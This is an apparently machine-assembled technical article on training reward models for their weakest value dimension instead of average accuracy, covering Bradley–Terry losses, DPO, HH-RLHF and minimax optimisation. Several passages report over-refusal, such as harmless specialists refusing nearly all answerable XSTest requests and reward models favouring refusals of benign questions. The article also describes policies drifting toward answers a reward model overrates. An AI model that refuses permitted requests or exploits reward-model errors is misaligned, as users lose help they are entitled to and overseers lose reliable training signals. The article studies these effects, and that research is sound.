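# Training reward models for their weakest value dimension instead of their average accuracy

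## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what averaging hides

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. Developers then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that produces the answers users see.

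A judgement that one answer is "better" combines several qualities, or dimensions, each with its own set of comparisons. One answer may be more helpful than another but less honest, or more cautious but less useful. Developers usually use average training, which minimises the mean loss over all comparisons or a fixed-weight average of the losses on each dimension. Worst-dimension training instead minimises the largest of these per-dimension losses, so it focuses on whichever dimension the model currently handles worst. The two methods can rank the same reward models differently, so the choice of method affects the resulting policy.

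### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a language model that can follow requests, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. In an early large example from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn they picked one of two possible answers and continued, so a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also say how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight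 as binary labels.

To get from labels to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, then for a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

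The predicted chance that the higher-scored response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 4.1 has no meaning by itself.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

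−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are level it is 0.69, and if the preferred answer trails by 2 it is 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The network that computes r is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal representation of the whole answer into one number.

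Researchers mostly report accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, with half credit for a tie. The two measures can diverge because accuracy ignores how large the score gap is when the model ranks a pair wrongly.

Policy training then maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, so the score determined nearly all of what the policy learned. To test how far they could rely on the score, they split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one of them and graded it with the other. The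 two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave the higher scores, because optimisation had moved the policy towards answers which that particular model overrated. A fixed test set therefore measures how well a reward model does on answers like those in the set, while training moves the policy towards whatever answers the model scores too generously. A dimension on which the reward model barely beats chance is an obvious place to expect such answers.

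### DPO, a policy that doubles as its own reward model

Most of the later experiments on weighting dimensions skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For any score function r, the best policy π under the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β is the penalty coefficient. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, which scores an answer as β times the log of the factor by which training has multiplied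 its probability. Results from DPO may not carry over to explicit reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same data, with the same loss and starting models. The implicit kind relied more on the particular words of an answer and did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit kind lost 3% of accuracy on average across five shifted test settings, and 7% at most.

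### Where the dimensions come from

Researchers get a separate set of comparisons for each dimension either by asking different questions about different conversations or by having the same answers rated several times.

To collect helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues had workers ask for help with a task and choose the more helpful answer. For harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so the other answer counts as preferred. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, contains far more helpfulness comparisons. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, but the second produced 52,000 and 2,000, and the third produced 22,000 and none. Pooling all three rounds and minimising the mean loss therefore gives helpfulness 73% of the weight by default.

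These weights matter most where the dimensions disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, in which every label reflects a hidden reward for each answer plus random noise. Suppose that for some type of answer pair, all the helpfulness labels favour one answer and all the harmlessness labels favour the other, in the proportions of HH-RLHF. The pooled loss is then lowest at a score gap of log(118/44), or about 1, in favour of the more helpful answer. The model would treat a systematic conflict as random disagreement with a 73–27 split, and it would rank the more harmful answer higher in every such pair. How often real pairs conflict in this way would need to be measured.

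A dimension can also lack comparisons of its own. Bai and colleagues treated honesty as part of helpfulness by telling workers that lying isn't helpful, but they did not expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest reward model reached 86% accuracy overall. The three comparisons it got confidently wrong all involved honesty, and in each it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

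In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, sampled four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train a reward model on these ratings alone, they averaged each answer's four ratings into one score, so the dimensions were already combined before training began. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) kept the dimensions separate. They formed all six pairs of answers per prompt and, for each dimension, kept only the pairs whose ratings on that dimension differed. This produces four comparison sets over the same prompts, and the same pair of answers can have opposite labels in different sets.

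In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts and had at least three people rate each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They drew on about 1,000 annotators, while the original *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 to rate some 37,000 answers. The ratings show that the list of dimensions is a design decision. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so they are close to being one dimension, and an average over the list counts it nearly twice. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06, and length alone doesn't make an answer better, so it makes little sense to protect verbosity as a value. Raters also agreed far less about coherence than about helpfulness, which affects how low the loss on each dimension can go.

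### Dimensions and groups of annotators

Much of the literature on worst-case preference training concerns disagreement between people and treats value dimensions as a side case. The worry is that using one score for everybody settles a political question without making the choice visible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who was sampled and how the loss combines their comparisons, rather than a neutral human preference, and that DPO has the same problem. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GR-DPO, a form of DPO that minimises the loss of the worst-served group.

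The mathematics applies to dimensions without change, since it needs only a finite list of losses, but the setting is different. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can give different answers to groups that want different things, which may remove the conflict between them. This doesn't work for a conflict between dimensions, because the same answer has to be both helpful and harmless. HH-RLHF is an intermediate case. Its helpfulness and harmlessness halves come from different conversations, and an attempt to extract instructions for a bank robbery is usually easy to recognize. In UltraFeedback, all four dimensions share the same prompts and can't be distinguished from the input.

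In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) define one reward function per objective, shared by everyone, and let groups differ in how much weight they give each objective. Under this formalism, two people can agree entirely about which answer is safer and still disagree about which is better.

The reasons for caring about the worst case differ too. When a model serves a group badly, the people in it have a grievance, and fairness may be reason enough to help them even if average performance falls. A value dimension can't be treated unfairly, so the case for protecting it has to rest on how neglecting it affects the policy's behavior.

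### Two models with the same average

Two models with nearly the same average score can differ widely in their weakest domain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six domains and uses the plain mean as the final score. In most domains the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so chance is 25%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 75.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, averages 75.4, so they look almost equal on a leaderboard sorted by the mean. Both do worst on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", but the Skywork model scores 37.5 there and Claude scores 54.4. The Skywork model makes up the difference on safety, factuality and questions with several right answers. The parallel with value dimensions is loose, since some of these domains are topics, such as mathematics, and Claude wasn't trained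 as a reward model.

A low score on one value dimension can come from the test format rather than a weakness in the model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five strong reward models on a set of ethical judgements and found overall accuracies between 70% and 75%. The models scored 93–98% on questions about virtues but only 42–56% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. When the prompt was reworded to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard version of those questions rose to 69–79%. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the test format, and a training rule that focuses on the lowest score would have been responding largely to that format.

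An invented example strips the choice down. Two reward models have these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 80 | 58 | 73.3 | 58 |
| Model B | 75 | 74 | 70 | 73.0 | 70 |

With accuracy standing in for loss, average training selects A, whose mean is a third of a point higher, while worst-dimension training selects B, whose lowest score is twelve points higher. A small change in the weights reverses the first result. If helpfulness and honesty share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A on the average once harmlessness counts for more than about 35% of the total, compared with 33% in a plain mean. At the 27% that harmlessness gets in the pooled HH-RLHF data, A's lead grows to a point and a half.

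There is a reasonable case for A. It orders more pairs correctly than B on two of the three dimensions, and its 58% on harmlessness may be near the best the labels allow, since Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But A's score carries little information about harm, so a policy trained against it for a long time could become much more harmful while its score kept rising. We cannot tell from test accuracy alone when B is the better model to train a policy on. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training set-up, and that choosing the highest scorer on a benchmark does not ensure a good policy.

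## How much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict inside one reward model

Worst-dimension training can only help where average training leaves a gap that other weights could close. One way to look for such a gap is to compare specialists, reward models trained on the comparisons for a single dimension, with a mixed model trained on all the comparisons. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict severely in very small models and mildly in large ones, at least on test pairs that resemble the training data.

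### A model trained on one dimension gets the other backwards

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one dimension scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on the other. Going along with a request tends to make an answer better in the helpfulness pairs and worse in the harmlessness pairs, so what a model learned from one set often led it to prefer the worse answer in the other.

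A model can fit both sets of labels if it first recognizes the kind of request and then scores compliance up or down. Bai and colleagues suspected that their mixed models did something like this and that larger models did it better, since the accuracy of larger models depended less on the mixture. A second experiment, in which they kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10, also suggested this. Going from 1 to 10 lowered the 13M model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the 52B model's by only 1.5%. A developer could therefore put a heavy fixed weight on harmlessness at the larger size and lose little accuracy on helpfulness, which leaves less need for an algorithm that tunes the weights.

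Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict more than most pairs of objectives. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training mixture, large models did as well on both the summaries and the original data as models trained on either alone. Some of the conflict also arises because workers marked the more harmful answer, so the data contain examples of what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request, for instance by explaining why it is dangerous. Judged by these data, a flat refusal is close to the best answer, which also encouraged policies that refuse often.

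In a footnote, Bai and colleagues say that penalizing bad behaviour more strongly in the reward used for policy training might improve a model's worst outputs. They didn't test this, and it concerns the policy's worst answers rather than a reward model's weakest dimension.

### What a mixed model loses

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the conflict in more detail but in much smaller models. They trained each of six language models, three SmolLM2 and three GPT-2, on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both. They used three random seeds for each combination and tested the resulting 54 reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks.

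Their main measure is retention, the share of what the specialists got right that the mixed model also got right. If C_H, C_S and C_HS are the items that the helpful specialist, the harmless specialist and the mixed model score correctly, then

retention = |C_HS ∩ (C_H ∪ C_S)| / |C_H ∪ C_S|.

Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the denominator includes any item that either specialist gets right, for whatever reason. In four adversarial sets from the LLMBar benchmark, for example, the wrong answers look helpful but don't do what the prompt asks. Harmless specialists scored 64–74% on these sets, and helpful specialists scored 21–41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that the harmless specialists mark down anything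 that looks helpful. On easy pairs that compare GPT-4 Turbo with the much weaker Alpaca 7B, they were right only 18% of the time. On one of the LLMBar sets, a mixed model identical to the helpful specialist could have a retention as low as 0.24, which is what the actual mixed models had. Without the four sets, average retention on helpfulness tasks rises from 0.57 to 0.65.

Plain accuracy is easier to interpret. Averaged over the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored 50% and the helpful specialists 51%. Over the harmlessness tasks, the mixed models scored 61% and the harmless specialists 71%. The mixed models lost more on harmlessness, as one would expect when most comparisons in HH-RLHF concern helpfulness. Weighting harmlessness more heavily might well recover part of that loss.

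Even those ten points are hard to interpret, because a specialist can do well on most safety tests by always favouring refusal. XSTest, a benchmark of alarming-sounding requests, has one part that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Should refuse | Should answer | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless specialists | 99 | 6 | 52 |
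| Helpful specialists | 12 | 91 | 51 |
| Mixed models | 86 | 64 | 75 |

The mixed models score lower than a specialist on each part, but only they can distinguish the two parts. A specialist's score is therefore a poor target for a mixed model on any test that rewards only one kind of behaviour.

### Neurons that both objectives use

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The helpful and harmless specialists shared about 50% of their combined selections, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons selected for only one specialist cut accuracy by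 at most 1.2 points.

Helpfulness and harmlessness could share neurons without conflicting, since both could draw on the same general features of a text. To test for conflict, the researchers used activation patching. They replaced the activations of chosen neurons in a mixed model with those from the helpful specialist, then separately with those from the harmless specialist, and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. A task scores +1 if both replacements move accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they move it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect. On harmlessness tasks the shared neurons averaged −0.50 and random neurons +0.38, so the two specialists seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks the figures were −0.04 and +0.09, almost no difference, so the evidence for competition comes only from the eight harmlessness tasks.

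Mixed training also seems to make scores less decisive. Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed models gave scores closer to zero than the specialists did, even on pairs they ranked correctly. Bai and colleagues had found that their mixed models were slightly under-confident, while models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated.

### Whether larger models escape the conflict

If the two objectives compete for neurons, a bigger network should have more room to represent them separately. Tanwar and Atanasova's accuracies on HH-RLHF's own validation pairs provide a rough test of this. Each specialist is tested on its own half of the data, and the mixed model is tested on both halves. The last column is the specialists' average accuracy minus the mixed model's accuracy.

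| Model | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Mixed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap nearly disappears by 1.7 billion parameters, which agrees with the trend Bai and colleagues saw. The GPT-2 family shows no steady improvement, though its largest mixed model varied far more between seeds than any other. The 2026 results mostly describe the small end of the same range of model sizes, so they don't really contradict the 2022 results.

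The gap closes more slowly on unfamiliar test questions. Average retention on harmlessness tasks rises from 0.53 for the smallest SmolLM2 model to 0.73 for the largest, and on helpfulness tasks it rises from 0.58 to 0.65. The 1.7B mixed model still gets almost a third of the answerable XSTest requests wrong. These figures may matter more than the validation accuracies, since policy training also produces unfamiliar answers.

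Evidence from larger models is more encouraging about safety. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on growing amounts of data. On the safety pairs of the benchmark RewardBench, the 1.5B model's loss kept falling, while the losses of the 7B and 72B models fell and then levelled off with accuracy above 90%, when they had little left to gain on that test. However, greater size does not reliably improve reward models. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in two families of ordinary reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, the 7B and 8B versions outperform the 20B and 27B versions. The reward models it introduces, which reason in writing before they choose an answer, kept improving from 7B to 32B.

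### Beyond helpfulness and harmlessness

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures six dimensions separately: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its benchmark, MRMBench, freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from the model's internal representation of a single answer, instead of comparing the scores of two answers. High accuracy shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses it to compute the final score.

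No model ranked near the top on all six dimensions. On the easier version of the benchmark, the reward models GPM-Gemma-2B and RM-Gemma-2B have similar averages, 74.6% and 74.4%, but score 74.0% and 54.5% on harmlessness. Both models are the same size, so this gap is unlikely to come from capacity and more likely to come from differences in training. The averages may also be somewhat unreliable. Several unrelated models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is what would happen if the classifiers always guessed the more common label, and another model also scores 54.5% on harmlessness.

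Huo and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict policy performance. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, trained a policy against each, and found a correlation above 0.8 between the probe's accuracy on a dimension and the policy's win rate on it. This is some evidence that a weak dimension in the reward model becomes a weak dimension in the policy. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they had seen, so their dimensions may have improved together, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of improving just one.

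Results by subject are equally uneven. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested generative reward models, which write a critique and then name the better answer instead of giving a score. These included two 7B models from RM-R1. On RewardBench 2, the one that started from a general-purpose Qwen model scored 72.7% on safety and 55.7% on mathematics. The one that started from a model specialized in reasoning scored 52.2% and 67.8%. Each starting model already had the same imbalance before any reward training, so a reward model's weakness in a domain can come partly from the model it started from.

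### Three causes of a weak dimension

A low score doesn't reveal why a dimension is weak, and the remedy depends on the reason. Noisy labels are one possibility. Leaving those aside, the main causes are true conflict, too little data and too little model capacity. Su and colleagues give a formula that helps to separate them. If training minimizes a sum of losses L_d with weights λ_d, one small step changes the loss on dimension e by approximately

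ΔL_e ≈ −η [ λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ ],

where η is the step size and g_d is the gradient of L_d, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The first term in the brackets is the progress that dimension e makes from its own comparisons, and it is small when λ_e is small. The remaining terms are the side effects of training on everything else. They are negative when a change that improves another dimension makes e worse, and if they outweigh the first term, the loss on e goes up.

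**True conflict** occurs when the labels for two dimensions rank the same pair in opposite ways, or do so for pairs that no model could tell apart. A larger model or more data then can't satisfy both, and changing the weights only determines which dimension the model gets wrong. UltraFeedback contains such pairs, but in HH-RLHF true conflict should be limited to borderline requests. Negative side effects in the formula can also arise when a small network has to use the same neurons for two rules that a larger one could hold separately, so they don't prove true conflict.

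**Too little data** can mean that comparisons are missing or that others outnumber them. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) adapted 8B and 14B judges, models that pick the better answer, to general chat comparisons. The judges improved on all four held-out benchmarks of general judging, but their safety performance on RewardBench 2 got worse. In *WildReward* (2026), which learns from real users' conversations, leaving out the data that validate refusals significantly degraded the reward model. Su and colleagues added domains one at a time to a 7B model. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench started at 71.9%, fell to 68.0% after training on mathematics and code, and rose to 82.2% after safety comparisons were added. Adding them lowered mathematics performance by 1.3 points on RewardBench and by 3.0 points on an average of four test sets.

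Weighting can help when a domain's comparisons are outweighed by those from other domains, but it can't make up for missing comparisons. In a later experiment by Su and colleagues, long mathematical critiques supplied 63% of the training text, code 22% and safety 15%. Rebalancing the three shares raised accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and lowered it by only 0.1 on mathematics. These gains came from a fixed correction, without tracking the worst domain during training.

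**Too little capacity** means that the model has adequate comparisons for each dimension but can't represent all the rules at once. The 13M model of Bai and colleagues and the smallest SmolLM2 model fit this description. At 7B it looks less likely, at least for separate subjects. Su and colleagues trained a specialist for each domain, then trained one student of the same size to imitate whichever specialist matched the prompt. Over 12 test sets, the student averaged 86.0% on mathematics, 73.9% on code and 78.6% on safety, compared with 86.9%, 74.1% and 76.4% for the specialists. One 7B model evidently has room for all three, so where ordinary mixed training did worse than the specialists, the cause was how it combined the domains. Helpfulness and harmlessness could be harder to combine, because it is rarely as easy to tell from a prompt which of them should decide as it is to tell that the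 prompt is about code.

Comparison with a specialist also shows when there is almost nothing to gain. On the code part of RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, the mixed model that Su and colleagues trained from Qwen scored 53.7%, far below its 93.9% on safety. A rule that follows the lowest accuracy would put most of the weight on code. But the specialist trained only on code reached just 56.4%, so the potential gain from that extra weight is less than three points.

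## What optimising the weakest dimension asks for

Suppose that a reward model with parameters θ has losses L₁(θ), …, L_k(θ) on k dimensions, each an average over that dimension's own comparisons. Average training minimises Σ_i w_i L_i(θ) for fixed weights, while worst-dimension training solves

min_θ max_i L_i(θ),

so only the highest loss counts. The two objectives are closer than they look, because the highest loss is itself a weighted average:

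max_i L_i(θ) = max_{w ∈ Δ} Σ_i w_i L_i(θ).

Here Δ is the simplex, the set of all dimension weights. The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it, and putting all the weight on the largest number gives that number. Worst-dimension training therefore minimises the loss under the least favourable weights instead of one chosen set. If the trained model's worst-dimension loss is 0.65, its weighted loss is at most 0.65 under any weights.

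Average training can also produce a minimax model if the developer guesses the right fixed weights and both the losses and the set of available models are convex. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that, under this convexity condition, every efficient model minimises the weighted average for some choice of weights. A model is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other model does better on one dimension without doing worse on another. Worst-dimension training amounts to a way of finding the right weights, and the usual algorithm adjusts them while the model trains.

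### From groups of data to dimensions

Researchers developed this objective for groups of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied classifiers that learn misleading shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst of a set of possible test distributions. If that set is too broad, training guards against implausible cases, so their method, group DRO, limits the set to mixtures of known groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. These mixtures correspond to the points of the simplex. In GR-DPO, Ramesh and colleagues apply the same formula to the preference loss, and they mention helpful and harmful data as possible groups alongside groups of people.

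A parallel line of work began in fairness research. Many fairness methods require a classifier to have equal error rates on different groups of people, which it can achieve by doing worse on the groups it handles well. Martinez and colleagues proposed minimising the highest group loss instead. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) added algorithms with convergence proofs and extended the approach to overlapping groups. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, its minimax model had error rates between roughly 0.295 and 0.325 across race and gender groups. A model trained to equalise the errors had rates of 0.38 to 0.39, so it was less accurate for every group.

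### A worked example: refusing or answering

Suppose that a reward model has to compare a refusal with an answer to a borderline request. Let d be the refusal's score minus the answer's score, so that p = σ(d) is the model's probability that refusing wins. Helpfulness labels favour refusal 20% of the time and harmlessness labels favour it 70% of the time. The model sees the same prompt and answers in both cases, so it has to use one value of p for both. Its losses are

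L_help(p) = −0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p)

L_harm(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

If the pooled data contain three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, refusal wins 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 32.5% of the pooled comparisons. Average training sets p to that rate, 0.325. Worst-dimension training sets p to 0.5, where both losses are ln 2, about 0.693.

| | p | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss | Pooled loss |
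|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 0.325 | 0.539 | 0.905 | 0.631 |
| Worst-dimension training | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Separate p for each dimension | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.528 |

The same thing happens for any two opposed label rates, a below one half and b above it. The loss for a label rate r is −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p), which falls until p reaches r and rises afterwards. At p = 0.5 it equals ln 2 for every r. Lowering p from 0.5 moves it away from b and raises the loss for b above ln 2. Raising p from 0.5 moves it away from a and raises the loss for a above ln 2. The larger of the two losses is therefore lowest only at p = 0.5.

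The strength of the labels doesn't affect this result. If helpfulness labels favoured refusal 1% of the time and harmlessness labels 51%, the model would still end up indifferent, even though the helpfulness labels are nearly unanimous and the harmlessness labels are almost evenly split. Label strength changes only the weights a developer would need to get p = 0.5 from average training. Harmlessness would need a weight of (0.5 − a) / (b − a), which is 60% in the original example and 98% in this one.

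The penalised objective scales each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so if refusing and answering score equally, the starting model's odds between them don't change. Worst-dimension training gives them equal scores in this example. Average training scores refusing 0.73 lower than answering, which at β = 0.1 cuts the odds of refusing by a factor of about 1,500. Whether worst-dimension training is an improvement here depends on how the starting model already handles such requests.

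The conflict disappears if the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because it can then set p = 0.2 on helpfulness prompts and p = 0.7 on harmlessness prompts, and both losses fall below ln 2. Martinez and colleagues give the general formula. For an input x, the best prediction under fixed weights is an average of the groups' label rates, with each group counting in proportion to its weight and to how common x is in that group. If the group can be identified from x, the best prediction is that group's label rate, and every group reaches its lowest possible loss. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of averaging for a reward model that pools people with different preferences, and respond with an egalitarian rule for training the policy.

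HH-RLHF should therefore mostly avoid the conflict, although a measurement by Lee, Cho and Park (2026) in *Which Preferences to Train On?* seems to suggest otherwise. They had a language model answer HH-RLHF test prompts and scored the answers with a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model. The two models agreed on which of two answers was better only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement is probably due to error in the harmlessness model, which they found rewards refusals of questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", where the two values don't conflict.

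### What follows from the objective

**Losses equalise where dimensions trade off.** Suppose harmlessness alone has the highest loss, and a small change to the model would reduce it. The change may slightly raise the other losses, but the worst loss still falls because the others started lower. A minimax model has no such change left, so either at least two dimensions share the highest loss or the worst dimension is already as good as the model can make it. The second case occurs with label rates of 20% and 40%, where the minimax choice is p = 0.4. This fits the 40% dimension exactly and leaves the losses at 0.59 and 0.67. With more than two dimensions, some can stay below the shared maximum. When Diana and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities, three groups ended with nearly equal errors and another had a slightly lower one.

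A model with equal losses on every dimension is minimax if it is also weakly Pareto optimal, a condition given in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025). Weak Pareto optimality means that no other model lowers every loss at once, and a model with a lower worst loss would have to do that. Equal losses alone are not enough, because a model can be equally bad on every dimension.

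**Duplicating a dimension doesn't change the maximum.** It does change an equally weighted average, as with the near-duplicate correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The same issue arises in decision theory when someone has to choose without knowing how probable each state of the world is. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares decision rules for this problem by the axioms they satisfy. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example with two options whose payoffs in two states are (8, 2) and (1, 7). If both states count equally, the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. Splitting the second state into two identical ones changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the choice. The lowest payoffs are 2 and 1 before and after the split, so a rule based only on the worst case selects the first option both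 times.

**Adding or splitting a dimension can't lower the optimal worst loss.** Adding a dimension can't lower any model's maximum loss, so it can't lower the best achievable maximum. Neither can splitting one, because the loss on the original dimension is an average of the losses on its parts, and at least one part's loss must be as high as that average. Suppose that 30% of the labels on a single dimension favour refusal. The best model gives refusal a probability of 0.3 and has a loss of 0.611. If a developer splits the labels into two equal halves that the model can't tell apart, with 10% of labels favouring refusal in one and 50% in the other, the probability that minimises the worst loss moves to 0.5. The worst loss rises to 0.693, although no label has changed.

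This increase is limited because a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of ln 2 on every dimension. The optimal worst loss therefore can't exceed ln 2, however finely a developer divides the list. But too fine a list can make this constant model optimal. If each comparison counted as a dimension and at least one pair of answers appeared with both labels, no model could have a worst loss below ln 2.

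**A minimax model can be needlessly bad on the other dimensions.** When the model in the refusal example can tell the prompts apart, the lowest possible harmlessness loss is 0.611. Helpfulness loss is below this for any p from 0.07 to 0.42, so all these values give the same worst loss. Only p = 0.2 is Pareto-optimal, but the minimax objective doesn't favour it over the other values in that range. Martinez and colleagues therefore consider only Pareto-optimal models. Diana and colleagues choose the minimax model with the lowest overall error, and *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fair classification, can apply a similar tie-break using accuracy.

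Breaking ties makes the choice partly sensitive to duplicate dimensions. Overall error depends on how many times each dimension is counted, and so does leximin, a rule that compares the second-worst losses when the worst are equal. Leximin treats two models with losses of (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5) as equally good. If the second dimension is duplicated, the losses become (0.5, 0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), and leximin prefers the second model. Gustafsson proves that no rule can be indifferent to duplicates, always prefer an option that is better in one respect and worse in none, and also meet three basic consistency conditions. For reward models the problem seems minor, since a duplicate can then affect only the choice among models with the same worst loss.

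### Comparing losses or accuracies

Researchers usually apply the rule to losses and then report the worst accuracy, but a model's losses can be nearly equal while its accuracies are far apart. In the refusal example, the helpfulness and harmlessness losses at p = 0.49 are 0.68 and 0.70, but the accuracies are 80% and 30% because the model still scores answering slightly higher than refusing. Raising p to 0.51 barely changes the losses but changes the accuracies to 20% and 70%.

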